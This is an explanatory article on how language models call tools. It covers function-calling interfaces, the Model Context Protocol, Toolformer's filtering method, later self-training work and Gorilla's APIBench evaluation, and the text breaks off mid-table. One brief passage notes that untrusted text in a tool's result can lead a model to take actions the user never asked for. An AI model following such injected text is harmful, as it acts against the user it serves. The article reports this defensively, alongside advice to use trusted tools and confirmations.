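# Tool-using language models: Toolformer, Gorilla, ToolLLM and the question of agency

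## How a language model calls a tool

A tool-using language model is connected to other software so that some of the text it produces causes programs to run. On its own, a language model only reads text and produces more, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It cannot open a web page or charge a credit card, but it can write a request for such an action in an agreed format. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, finds these requests, runs the program each one names and adds the result to the model's context, which is all the text the model can read when it produces its next token. The program is called a tool, and the written request is a tool call. Harnesses reach most tools through an application programming interface (API), the set of named functions and arguments that one program uses to call another.

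Tools help make up for limits built into language models. In their survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note that a model's knowledge ends with its training data and that models have trouble with exact computation and live information. The survey also describes how researchers moved from asking models to use tools to training them to do so, and its history includes three systems from 2023. Toolformer learned from API calls inserted into its own training text, Gorilla combined training on API use with retrieved documentation, and ToolLLM extended training to thousands of real APIs.

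Companies now sell many tool-using models as "agents", but people disagree about whether the word fits a model that only writes text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) defines an agentic language model, in engineering terms, as a language model plus a harness. A single request shows how the two divide the work.

### One request from start to finish

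Suppose a user asks an assistant what the weather is like in Paris. The steps here follow OpenAI's current developer guide, *Function calling*, but the tool is slightly simplified.

The harness acts first. It places a tool schema in the context, next to the user's question. A schema is a structured description of a tool's name, purpose and arguments:

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Look up current conditions in one city.",
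  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city": {"type": "string", "description": "City, then country"},
      "unit": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}
    },
    "required": ["city", "unit"]
  }
}
```

The schema is written in JSON, a common format for labelled data. It requires both arguments and allows only two values for the unit. It does not describe how the tool works.

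The model then produces its first output:

```json
{"name": "get_weather",
 "arguments": {"city": "Paris, France", "unit": "celsius"}}
```

Writing this call is all the model does to run the tool. The tool's name comes from the schema and "Paris" from the question. The model chose "celsius" from the two units the schema permits. "France" appears in neither the schema nor the question. The model added it, so a user in Paris, Texas, would get the wrong weather from a well-formed call.

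Generation stops here and the harness takes over. It has to tell a call apart from ordinary prose, which is why designers give calls a distinctive form (Toolformer used special tokens for the purpose). OpenAI's interface delivers each call to the developer's application as a separate record with the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier. The application decodes the arguments and runs the matching code:

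```python
args = json.loads(call.arguments)
if call.name == "get_weather":
    result = get_weather(args["city"], args["unit"])
else:
    result = "Error: no tool named " + call.name
```

Here `get_weather` is an ordinary function that a programmer wrote, perhaps one that queries a weather service. The harness labels whatever comes back with the call's identifier, so that the model can match results to calls when there are several:

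```json
{"call_id": "call_17",
 "output": {"temperature": 15, "unit": "celsius"}}
```

Now the harness makes a second request to the model. The model keeps no memory of the first one, so the context must again hold the schema and the question, this time with the call and its result added. From this the model writes the text that the user finally reads:

```text
It is 15 °C in Paris at the moment.
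```

OpenAI's guide divides this exchange into five steps. The harness offers the tool, the model writes the call, the harness executes it, the harness sends back the result, and the model writes the answer.

The model has no way in this exchange to check what the harness did. In OpenAI's sample code, the weather function returns 15 degrees for Paris, 18 for Bogotá and 20 for everywhere else, without consulting a weather service. Another function, for sending email, prints the message on the developer's screen and returns the status "sent" without sending anything. A model that reads this status could reasonably tell the user that the email is on its way. The harness also has no way to determine from a valid call whether the user wanted it. If the model writes the wrong order number into a refund request, the refund code will run just as it would with the right one.

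### Prompting and training

A model can come to write calls in the right format because its instructions describe that format. A developer might put these lines into the prompt:

```text
To look up current weather, write WEATHER[city] on a line of its own, then stop.
For instance, a question about the cold in Oslo calls for WEATHER[Oslo].
```

The harness searches the output for the pattern and runs the lookup when it finds it. The model's weights don't change, and adding a tool takes another line or two of text. Hu and colleagues credit this approach with flexibility and low deployment cost, but they also find that it is slow, uses many tokens and is brittle on long tasks. It is brittle because the model may write "Weather: Oslo", which the pattern misses, or continue past the bracket and invent a temperature.

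The alternative is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Here the examples contain tool calls, so the model's weights come to encode the format. The effort shifts from writing prompts to building a dataset, which Hu and colleagues consider the main difficulty of the method. Later work rewards models for the results of their calls instead of training them to imitate examples.

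Commercial systems combine instruction and training. According to OpenAI's guide, the service inserts the developer's schemas into the system message (the standing instructions at the start of the context) in a syntax the model was trained on. Because the model learns only the syntax and the general habit of calling tools in training, and gets the particular tools from the context, it can call a function written after its training ended.

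Both approaches began before 2023. Hu and colleagues count WebGPT, LaMDA and TALM among the early explorations. WebGPT browsed the web to gather evidence for long answers, and LaMDA, a dialogue model, used a calculator and a translator. TALM was closest to the later work on APIs because its developers trained fairly small models to write tool calls and use the results. Hu and colleagues place PAL (program-aided language models) in the next stage, the rise of prompting in 2022 and 2023. PAL needed no such training. It prompted a model to express a problem as code, which a computer then ran, and this made arithmetic more precise. These projects had the basic cycle of call, execution and result, but no common format that let a developer give a model an arbitrary new tool.

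### Function-calling interfaces

On 13 June 2023, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* introduced such a format with new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Developers could describe functions to these models in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the fields and types that a piece of JSON must contain. OpenAI had fine-tuned the models both to detect when a request needs a function and to write JSON that fits the function's signature. One of its examples turned a question about the weather in Boston into a call with a location and a unit, much like the Paris call above.

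The same announcement proposed using function calls to extract structured data from text, which does not require running a tool. A developer who wants a list of the people in a Wikipedia article can define a function called `extract_people_data`, with fields for name, birthday and location, and keep the arguments that the model writes. Whether a call leads to any action depends on the software that receives it.

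A schema constrains the form of a call much better than its content. Today's interface has a strict setting that holds arguments to the schema, so a model cannot set the unit to kelvin when it calls the Paris tool, but it can still enter the wrong city. Developers can make errors less likely by designing the schema well. OpenAI's guide advises against a function such as `toggle_light(on, off)`, because a model could set both values to true. It also suggests an "intern test" of whether a person could use the function correctly with only the information that the model gets.

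Schemas also count against the context limit, and OpenAI bills them as input tokens on each request. The guide advises developers to make fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn, though it calls this a soft suggestion. Newer models can search for more tools as needed.

The result of a call enters the context as text, just as the user's instructions do. OpenAI acknowledged at the launch that this creates a security problem. Someone had already shown that untrusted text in a tool's output could lead a model to take actions the user never asked for. OpenAI advised developers to rely on trusted tools and to have users confirm any action with real-world effects, such as a purchase.

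### The Model Context Protocol

Function calling standardised the exchange between a model and an application, but each application's developers still had to write their own connection to every calendar, database or weather service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, standardises these connections. Someone who runs a weather service can write one MCP server, and any application that follows the protocol can use it.

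The protocol defines three kinds of participant, called hosts, clients and servers. The host is the AI application, such as the coding assistant Claude Code. It runs one or more clients, which exchange messages with servers. A server offers tools and may also offer resources (files and other data) and ready-made prompts. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the host controls which connections clients may make and enforces the rules on consent. In the terms of the Paris example, the host and clients are part of the harness, and the server connects the harness to the tool.

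Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the current specification that deals with tool calls, sets out the order of messages. The client asks the server for its list of tools and receives their schemas. The host shows these to the model. When the model writes a call, the client translates it into a message like this one:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 41, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_weather",
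            "arguments": {"city": "Paris, France", "unit": "celsius"}}}
```

A real message also carries the protocol version and some details about the client. The server runs the tool and replies to the client, which passes the result to the model. Because the model and server never exchange anything directly, the host can intervene between them. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call; it uses "should" for this and "must" for binding rules.

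A tool call can return a protocol error or a tool execution error. A protocol error means that the request itself was faulty, for instance because it named a tool that does not exist. A tool execution error means that the tool received the request but could not carry it out, for instance because a flight search was given a departure date in the past. Clients should pass execution errors on to the model because they can help it correct the call. In the flight example, a message that includes today's date would help the model choose a valid departure date. Clients may also pass on protocol errors, but according to the specification these are less likely to help.

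The version of 28 July 2026 made the protocol stateless, meaning that the server can handle each request without remembering a session. If a server keeps a shopping basket, it returns an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3` when it creates the basket, and the model has to copy that identifier into every later call. The release post, Model Context Protocol (2026), defends the change partly by arguing that the model can read such an identifier and pass it from one tool to another, which it could not do with session data hidden in the connection.

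Anthropic no longer owns the protocol. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) announced its transfer to a fund that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI had co-founded under the Linux Foundation, and reported more than 10,000 active public servers. According to a post by the Model Context Protocol project, the main MCP software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month by July 2026. Downloads are a loose measure because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. The same post gives a more informative figure from one company, Honeycomb, where agents now make nearly 20% of all monthly interactive queries. The July version of the protocol is still current in early December 2026, and Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) schedules the next for 30 March 2027.

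The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers the exchange of messages, and its overview leaves open how an application uses its model. An application may permit one tool call or hundreds, and MCP works the same way in either case.

### Four decisions in a tool call

Many things had to go right for the Paris request to succeed. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* gives a less straightforward example, in which a user asks whether to bring an umbrella today. The model might call a weather tool, answer from general knowledge or ask where the user is. It must therefore choose whether to call a tool at all, and it can err by calling too rarely as well as too often. Developers can also make this choice for the model. Since 2023, OpenAI's interface has let them require a call to a specific function.

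When a model needs to call a tool, it has to choose which one. This is trivial if the only tool is a weather function, but harder if an application connects to dozens of servers whose tools overlap. Anthropic reports that models then have trouble choosing the right one. It suggests using names that show which service a tool belongs to, such as `asana_search` and `jira_search`, and offering fewer, broader tools. For example, one `schedule_event` function can replace separate functions for listing users, listing events and creating an event.

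A model can choose the right tool and still write the wrong arguments. After Anthropic launched web search for its Claude models, its engineers noticed that Claude kept needlessly adding "2025" to its queries, which skewed the results. They fixed this by rewording the tool's description. It is often safer to give the model fewer arguments to write. If a customer has already selected an order in the application, for example, OpenAI advises developers to give the model a refund function with no parameters and to fill in the order number in code.

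Finally, after the result arrives, the model may answer the user, or it may call another tool if the result was incomplete. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a basic remedy for failed calls, in which the harness shows the model the error message and lets it correct the arguments, try a different tool or report the failure. The model can do this only if the harness runs it again with the tools still available, which a harness built for one call and one answer does not do.

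## How Toolformer learned when to call a tool

Whether a tool call helps depends partly on the model. One model may need to look up the length of the Nile, while another can recall it from training. Human labellers can only guess which calls a model needs, and their labels are expensive. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had the model do most of the labelling. They got it to write tool calls into ordinary web text, ran the calls, and kept those whose results helped the model predict the words that came next. They then fine-tuned the model on the text with these calls included.

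The model was GPT-J, an open language model with 6.7 billion parameters, and the text came from CCNet, a large collection of web pages. The five tools were a calculator, a calendar that returns the current date, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator into English, and Atlas, a question-answering language model that looks up documents before it answers. The researchers could have used any other tool that takes and returns text, as long as they could write a few examples of its use.

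### Proposing and running the calls

For each tool, the researchers wrote a prompt with a short instruction and two to five examples. One example places a call just before the answer in a sentence about Joe Biden's birthplace: `Joe Biden was born in [QA("Where was Joe Biden born?")] Scranton`. The prompt ended with a new text, and GPT-J had to add calls to it in the same way.

The researchers computed the probability that GPT-J would start a call at each position in the new text. They kept up to five positions per text where this probability was above 5%, and had the model write up to five different calls at each. Suitable texts for the calculator and the translator were scarcer, so for these tools they dropped the 5% minimum and allowed up to 20 positions per text, with up to ten calls at each.

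Software then ran all the calls and stored the results. For the calendar, the researchers needed the date each web page was written, since "today" on an old page means that day. They took the date from the page's URL and discarded pages without one, which left about 18% of the texts.

### Keeping the calls that help

A well-formed call can still be pointless. To find the useful ones, Schick and colleagues measured how well GPT-J predicted the text after the call's position, with and without the tool's reply. Their measure is a weighted loss, which is low when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually follow:

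```text
L(z) = −(w₀·log p₀ + w₁·log p₁ + w₂·log p₂ + w₃·log p₃ + w₄·log p₄)
```

Here p₀ is the probability of the first token after the position, p₁ that of the second, and so on, and z is any extra text given to the model first. The weights are 1/3, 4/15, 1/5, 2/15 and 1/15. Later tokens have no weight, so a call scores well only if it comes just before the words it helps predict. z goes before the whole passage because GPT-J had not yet been trained on calls in the middle of a sentence, and putting one there would have made its predictions worse.

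The filter compares three versions of z:

```text
L⁺ = L(call with its result)
L⁻ = the smaller of L(no call) and L(call without its result)

Keep the call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ
```

The threshold τ was 1.0 for most tools and 0.5 for the calculator and the translator.

L⁻ includes the call without its result because the wording of a call can reveal what comes next. GPT-J wrote its candidate calls with the whole text in view, including the part after the call. In one passage about the temperature of Venus, it proposed `Calculator(735 / 499)` shortly before the text mentions "735 / 499". Reading the call makes those numbers easier to predict, even without the calculator's result. Comparing only with "no call" would credit the tool for this improvement. But if the call without its result makes the following text harder to predict, comparing only with that call could make the result look helpful merely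 because it undoes the harm. Because L⁻ is the lower of the two losses, the result has to beat both alternatives by at least τ.

A sentence from the paper illustrates the arithmetic: "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." Suppose that GPT-J proposes `Calculator(400 / 1400)` just before "29", and the calculator returns 0.29. The weights below are real, but the probabilities are invented.

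| Next token | Weight | No call | Call without result | Call with result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 1/3 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| % | 4/15 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| ) | 1/5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| passed | 2/15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| the | 1/15 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Weighted loss** | | **1.738** | **1.507** | **0.573** |

With no call, the token "29" contributes one third of −log 0.02 (natural log), or about 1.304, to the loss. Adding the other four tokens gives 1.738. The unanswered call has a slightly lower loss of 1.507, so this becomes L⁻. The call's score is therefore 1.507 − 0.573 = 0.934, with almost all of the gain coming from the token "29". This score meets the calculator's threshold of 0.5 but would miss a threshold of 1.0. If the comparison were with "no call" alone, the score would be 1.165 and the call would pass both thresholds.

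Since the weights add up to 1, a score also measures the change in the average probability of the next few tokens (a weighted geometric average). A score of 1.0 means that this average rises by a factor of about 2.7.

The paper lists scores for some real calls. In a text that gives the Nile's length as 6,853 kilometres, GPT-J queried the question-answering tool for the river's length just before the number appeared. The tool returned "6,853 km", and the call scored 2.08, which corresponds to an eightfold rise in average probability. Another page contained the line "Catch this fast train to success!" GPT-J searched Wikipedia for "Fast train success", which returned a passage about a 1971 single by the band April Wine. The researchers judged this call useless, but it scored 0.92.

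The "fast train" call narrowly misses the threshold of 1.0 for Wikipedia searches. A calendar call that supplied a date in April just before the words "Easter Egg Hunt" also fails, scoring only 0.33, although the researchers considered it useful. The filter measures how much a call helps with prediction, which only roughly matches a person's idea of usefulness. Schick and colleagues thought that a few bad calls in the training data might even help by teaching the model not to trust every result.

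### Training and use

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J on the texts that still had calls in them, with up to 25,000 examples per tool. Apart from the calls, the texts were unchanged, so the model kept learning to predict ordinary prose. To check that the calls didn't make it worse at this, the researchers trained a second copy of GPT-J on CCNet text without calls and compared the two on unseen pages with tool use switched off. Both had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 10.5 on CCNet and 10.3 on Wikipedia text. The original GPT-J had scored 9.9 on the Wikipedia text, so the extra training on web pages slightly increased the error there, but the calls did not increase it further.

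In the training data, an arrow separates each call from its result, as in `[Calculator(400 / 1400) → 0.29]`. When the finished model writes an arrow, the harness interrupts it, runs the call, inserts the result and a closing bracket, and lets the model continue its sentence. Unlike the Paris weather request, this exchange happens within a single piece of text, with no schema in the context. The model learned to use its five tools only through training, so adding a sixth would require more training.

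### What Toolformer could do

Schick and colleagues tested the model zero-shot, with an instruction but no examples of the task or of tool use. They compared it against the same model with tool calls disabled and against OpenAI's original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was not trained to follow instructions. All scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Toolformer | Calls disabled | GPT-3 | Tool it mostly used |
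|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx (missing facts) | 53.5 | 34.9 | 39.8 | Question answering |
| ASDiv (arithmetic problems) | 40.4 | 14.8 | 14.0 | Calculator |
| Natural Questions | 17.7 | 12.6 | 22.6 | Wikipedia search |
| Dateset (questions about dates) | 27.3 | 5.9 | 0.8 | Calendar |

In the T-REx test, a model completes a short factual statement, and its answer counts as correct if the right word is among the first five it writes. The statements come from Wikipedia, so the researchers switched off Wikipedia search for this test. Toolformer sent 98.1% of the examples to the question-answering tool instead. In these tests, the tool ran on a larger version of Atlas than the one used to help create the training data. The comparison with GPT-3 is therefore between one very large model and a pair of models, one of which specialises in factual questions.

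The gain on ASDiv is easier to interpret because the tool is a plain calculator, but only part of the gain comes from the calculator's output. Training on text with calls raised GPT-J's score from 7.5 to 14.8 even with the tools off. The researchers suspect that the model learned some arithmetic from the many worked results in its training data.

GPT-3 stayed ahead on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. The researchers had to remove the question-answering tool because Atlas, the model behind it, had trained on the same dataset. This left Toolformer with a simple keyword search that often returned poor matches. Translation was also disappointing. Calls to the translator helped with questions in other languages, but the extra training on CCNet had made the model worse at some of them. In German, for example, Toolformer scored 13.5, while the original GPT-J scored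 16.5.

The researchers repeated the procedure with three of the tools on four smaller models from the GPT-2 family. Those with 124 million and 355 million parameters did about as well without tools as with them, except that Wikipedia search helped somewhat. Clear gains appeared only at about 775 million parameters.

### Did the model decide when to call?

Schick and colleagues wanted a model that could "decide for itself *when* and *how* to use which tool", but the results above depend on a change to how Toolformer chose its next token. Under ordinary greedy decoding, a model always writes the most likely token, so it opens a call only if the opening bracket is the most likely. The researchers had Toolformer open a call whenever the bracket was among the ten most likely tokens (k = 10). They also limited it to one call per input so that it could not keep calling tools forever.

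On T-REx, the choice of k made a large difference:

| k | Examples with a call | Overall score | Score on examples without a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (calls disabled) | 0% | 34.9 | 34.9 |
| 1 (greedy decoding) | 40.3% | 47.8 | 44.3 |
| 3 | 82.8% | 52.9 | 29.0 |
| 10 | 98.1% | 53.5 | 22.5 |

At k = 1, the model tended to call a tool on the examples it would have done worse on alone. It scored 44.3 on the examples it answered without a tool, compared with an average of 34.9 across all examples when tools were unavailable. This implies that it would have scored only about 21 without a tool on the examples where it made a call. With the tool, it scored 53.0 on them. A plausible explanation is that the training filter removes calls for things that GPT-J could already predict.

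This selectivity disappeared at k = 10. The model now called a tool for nearly everything, and the few examples it still answered without one were harder for it than average. The overall score still rose, because calls usually helped on this benchmark and greedy decoding had made too few. The effect is even clearer on WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, where greedy decoding led to calls on just 8.5% of questions and raised the score from 18.9 to 19.3. With k = 10, Toolformer called a tool every time and scored 26.3.

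The claim that the model decides for itself is therefore truer of which tool it calls, and with what arguments, than of when it calls one. Toolformer chose among its tools and wrote the arguments without any hint from the user, and it picked the calculator for 97.9% of the arithmetic problems. But the timing of its calls in the main results depended heavily on the researchers' rule. They had also selected benchmarks on which they expected at least one tool to help, so calling tools all the time would do little harm to its scores. None of these tests measures needless calls. The paper reports that small changes in the wording of an input often affected whether the model called a tool.

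Newer models still struggle with this decision. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on tasks that ranged from trivial to impossible without a tool. By default, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Asking models to use tools sparingly often reduced necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones.

The same researchers then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations, recorded just before the model began its reply. Its predictions of whether the model would fail without a tool scored between 0.89 and 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. When the researchers used this prediction to supply the opening sentence of the reply (for example, that the model could solve the task directly), the number of calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. As with Toolformer at k = 10, the models contained information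 about when they needed a tool, but their calls did not reflect it well.

A method much like Toolformer's filter can show how far a model's choices about calling tools are from the best possible ones. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran each task once without a tool and once with a compulsory call, and took the difference between the two scores as the value of the call. They then let the models choose. In a test that asked for descriptions of people, places and other entities, Llama-3.2-3B called web search every time and Mistral-3.1-24B never did. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 searched in 32% of cases and scored 0.85, the same as it scored without search. Perfect choices would have given 0.94 with searches in 39% of cases, so GPT-5.5 made nearly the right number of calls but often made them in the wrong cases. No real system is likely to reach 0.94, because perfect choices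 require hindsight, but a model that gains nothing from its own choices can still improve a lot.

Santillana (2026), in *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, studied a small security model, with 662 million parameters, that writes well-formed tool calls. When prompts mentioned a shell command or a known software vulnerability but required no call, the model answered without calling a tool only 9% of the time. A model can evidently learn how to format a call without learning when to make one.

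### Chains, searches and sums

Toolformer could not use the result of one call as the input to another. The researchers had generated the calls for each tool separately, so the training data contained no chained calls, and the limit of one call per input ruled them out anyway. This mattered for a benchmark of facts that change over time, such as which club Cristiano Ronaldo plays for. The best approach would be to get the date from the calendar and then ask the question-answering tool about that date. Toolformer consulted the calendar on 0.2% of these examples. It still scored 16.3, compared with 13.7 for GPT-J, because it used the other tools without checking the date first.

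Toolformer also could not refine a search by rewording the query or looking further down the results, because it had only one query. The filter probably made this harder to learn. It kept only calls whose results had helped, so the training data included few failed searches, let alone second attempts after them.

Useful calculator calls were rare for a different reason. More than a million documents yielded 3,680 examples at the threshold of 0.5, and only 994 would have passed at 1.0, compared with 60,974 for Wikipedia search. For a calculator call to help, a text must state the result of a calculation, the numbers used in it must be available, and it must need only addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Few web pages meet these conditions. The researchers looked for promising pages in advance, such as those where three numbers appear close together and one can be calculated from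 the other two. GPT-J still had to choose the right calculation. In a medical text with the phrase "85 patients (23%)", it divided 85 by 23 and got 3.70, which has no meaning there, and the call scored −0.02.

Schick and colleagues suggest repeating the whole procedure as one remedy, with the trained model proposing the next set of calls. Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel (2022) had already used an iterative process, which they called self-play, in *TALM*. They began with a few demonstrations and improved their model over several rounds, though they trained it for particular tasks. Toolformer's filter also ignores how long a call takes and how much it costs, so a slow, expensive call passes as easily as an instant, free one if the reply is equally helpful.

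### Self-training since 2025

Hu and colleagues treat Toolformer as a starting point for research in which models generate their own training data for tool use. Later projects kept this idea, but most replaced Toolformer's test of whether a tool call helps the model predict ordinary text.

A common replacement is to check whether the model's final answer is correct. Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct descriptions of a calculator, a search engine and a translator, but no examples of how to use them. The model answered trivia questions and arithmetic problems, and the researchers fine-tuned it on its own correct attempts.

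When the researchers trained the model only on correct attempts that had used a tool, the share of trivia questions with a tool call rose from 14.5% to 67.0%, while accuracy fell from 75.8% to 65.9%. When they also included correct attempts without a tool, accuracy rose to 75.9% and the share of questions with a call fell to 6.6%. A model can answer correctly after a call it did not need, so the first dataset taught the model to call tools for questions it could already answer. The mixed dataset helped most on questions about obscure subjects, where accuracy on the final test was 35.3%, compared with 31.6% for the original model without tools. On arithmetic, the trained model still did slightly worse than the original model without a calculator.

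In *START*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) kept Toolformer's comparison between having a tool and not having one. Their model, QwQ-32B-Preview, writes long chains of reasoning before it answers. Ordinary prompts failed to make it run Python code while reasoning, but inserting a hint into the reasoning, such as a remark that Python might be a good idea, worked. The researchers collected problems that the model failed on its own but solved after a hint, and fine-tuned it on those solutions. They then used the new model to generate data for a second round of training, much as the Toolformer paper had proposed. The final model could run code up to six times per problem and scored 63.6% on a set of graduate-level science questions, an improvement of 5.5 points. The researchers wrote the hints and corrected some of the solutions by hand, so the process was not fully automatic.

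Calls in the middle of ordinary text, where Toolformer put them, have become less common. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) still used them in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, which trained small models to look up facts in a database as they write. Their harness interrupts the model for each lookup, as Toolformer's did. Toolformer's model labelled its own training text, but here GPT-4o, a much larger model, labelled 1,000 documents, and the researchers used these to train another model that labelled the rest. They also excluded the facts returned by the database from the training objective, so that the models would learn to look them up and be less likely to memorise them.

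On T-REx, lookups raised the score of a model with 124 million parameters from 41.2 to 54.6, under the same five-word rule that Schick and colleagues used. The conditions were favourable because both the database and the test draw on Wikipedia. Still, the model was far smaller than 775 million parameters, the size at which Toolformer's gains began. That threshold was probably due more to Toolformer's training method, which relied on small models to propose good calls, than to how large a model must be to use a tool.

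Toolformer's scoring idea also appears as a reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making its successful attempts more likely. In *IG-Search*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) reward each search by how much more probable the correct answer becomes with the retrieved documents than with random documents from other questions. Comparing with an empty context, as Toolformer's "no call" baseline does, worked less well in their experiments. They argue that adding documents changes the context's length and structure as well as its information, and that the changes in length and structure alone can shift the probabilities. A similar effect might explain why a passage about April Wine scored 0.92.

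Their experiments also showed that the model could learn to avoid searching altogether when searches that lowered the probability of the correct answer received the full penalty. The researchers reduced the penalty to a tenth of its size, which still discouraged poor queries without making it safest not to search.

*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses neither Toolformer's web text nor its loss filter. It starts with two copies of the same model. One invents a user's request, a list of tools and the correct call, and the other tries to produce that call. The first copy earns the highest reward for difficulty when the second succeeds between 25% and 75% of the time, so the tasks become harder as the second copy improves. This method raised the average score of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on five benchmarks from 24.9 to 47.8. Training the same model on existing datasets gave an average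 of at most 46.1, although the best of these datasets gave a much higher score on one benchmark of conversations with tools (62.0 against 50.6). Because the invented tasks come with a list of tools and a correct call, the model mainly practises choosing a tool and filling in its arguments. It gets much less practice at Toolformer's original problem, deciding whether to call a tool at all.

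## How Gorilla writes API calls and how they are checked

Toolformer had only five tools, which did quite different jobs. Choosing a machine-learning model to recognise objects in photographs is harder. In 2023, the website HuggingFace hosted 203,681 models, many of which did nearly the same thing, and a programmer had to write a model's exact name in a line of code to load it. In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to turn a request in plain English into such a line.

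Every request in the Gorilla study needs a call, so the model never has to decide whether to make one. It has to pick the right API from a collection too large to describe in its context, and then write the call exactly. The researchers tested it with and without retrieved documentation. Most of the results below are zero-shot, which in this paper means the model sees only the user's request and has to recall the API from training.

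The paper counts each machine-learning model as a separate API, even though one function, `torch.hub.load`, loads every model in one of the paper's three collections. In today's function-calling interfaces, that collection would look more like one tool with many possible arguments.

### Building APIBench

The researchers gathered model cards, the pages on which developers describe their models, from three websites. They took 94 from Torch Hub, 626 from TensorFlow Hub and 925 from HuggingFace, where they kept only the most downloaded models in each category. For each of these 1,645 APIs, they recorded the exact call with its arguments, example code, a description and any reported performance figures.

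The Gorilla researchers also needed requests that each API could satisfy. They wrote 18 examples by hand, six for each website, and GPT-4 wrote the rest, which were not edited by hand. For each API, GPT-4 received the documentation and three of the handwritten examples, and had to invent ten realistic requests without naming the API or hinting at it. The resulting benchmark, APIBench, contains 16,450 pairs, each with a request and an API call.

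In one pair, the user has a zoo as a customer and wants to detect the movements of different animals. The matching call is:

```python
hub.load('https://tfhub.dev/google/openimages_v4/ssd_mobilenet_v2/1')
```

Nobody could work out this address from the request, so a model without documentation can write it only if it learned the address in training.

Patil and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters, on these pairs. They turned each pair into a conversation of one user message and one reply containing the call, a short explanation and sample code. The model went through the training data five times. They set aside 10% of the HuggingFace requests and 20% of the others for testing.

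Toolformer's training data included only calls whose results had proved helpful. Gorilla learned by imitating reference answers whose sample code the researchers had not run.

### Matching the structure of a call

A simple way to grade a call is to compare its text with the reference answer, but this would reject harmless differences such as an extra space. Running the code and testing its output is difficult too, because a request can have many good answers. More than 40 of the available models can classify images, for example. The researchers chose to compare calls by their abstract syntax tree (AST), which represents a piece of code as a hierarchy of parts. The paper demonstrates the method on this call:

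```python
torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision:v0.10.0', 'densenet121', pretrained=True)
```

It loads DenseNet-121, an image classifier. The checking software first parses the call into a tree:

```text
torch.hub.load
├── repository: pytorch/vision    must match
├── model: densenet121            must match
└── pretrained: True              optional, ignored
```

The software then searches the APIBench database for an entry with the same function, repository and model as the call. An entry for `densenet161` has the same function and repository but a different model, so it does not match. The entry for `densenet121` matches on all three, which identifies the API the call refers to.

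The software ignores `pretrained` because Python lets programmers leave out arguments that have default values, so two valid calls to the same API can contain different arguments. For each API, the researchers listed the arguments that have to match, which for Torch Hub are the repository and the model. This rule is sensible, but a call with `pretrained=False` would still match, even though it would load the network without its trained weights and make its classifications worthless.

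A match shows that the API exists, but the API must also suit the request. The paper doesn't specify how close the call must be to the reference answer. Later evaluators who used APIBench accepted any call in the right domain, meaning the right category of task. Under that rule, a call to a different image classifier from the one in the reference answer would still be correct.

### Hallucinated calls and wrong calls

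Patil and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failed call. A hallucination is a call that matches nothing in the database, which they describe as "invoking an entirely imagined tool". An error is a call that uses a real API incorrectly, and in their results they count choosing the wrong API as an error. The percentages of correct calls, hallucinations and errors add up to 100.

One request asks for a Torch Hub API that converts recorded speech to text. GPT-4 replied with a hallucinated call:

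```python
torch.hub.load('snakers4/silero-models', 'asr', source='local')
```

The repository is real, but it has no model called `asr`. If GPT-4 had written the following call instead, it would have made an error:

```python
torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision', 'densenet121')
```

This model exists, but it classifies images and cannot transcribe speech.

The distinction is useful because a model that invents names needs a list of the real ones, while a model that picks the wrong API needs a better understanding of what each one does. But the test for hallucination is only as reliable as the database. The paper's example of a wrong call comes from Anthropic's Claude, which answered the speech request with code for another library, torchaudio. The Torch Hub entries all use `torch.hub.load`, so under a literal reading of the definition this call is a hallucination too. GPT-4 sometimes wrote `your_model_name`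 where a HuggingFace model's name should go. The paper lists this as a hallucination, though a programmer would probably read it as a blank to fill in.

An imagined model name can differ from a real one by a single letter. The first figure in the revised version of Patil and colleagues' paper, published at NeurIPS in 2024, shows Gorilla's answer to the speech request as correct. The figure gives the model's name as `silero_sst`, but the name on PyTorch's page *Silero Speech-To-Text Models* is `silero_stt`. This may be a typing mistake, but the call as printed would not load the model.

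### Results without documentation

The original paper compares Gorilla with LLaMA-7B before fine-tuning and with three commercial models from early 2023. The table gives the percentage of correct calls, with the percentage of hallucinated calls in brackets.

| Model | Torch Hub | HuggingFace | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0 (100) | 0 (97.57) | 0 (100) |
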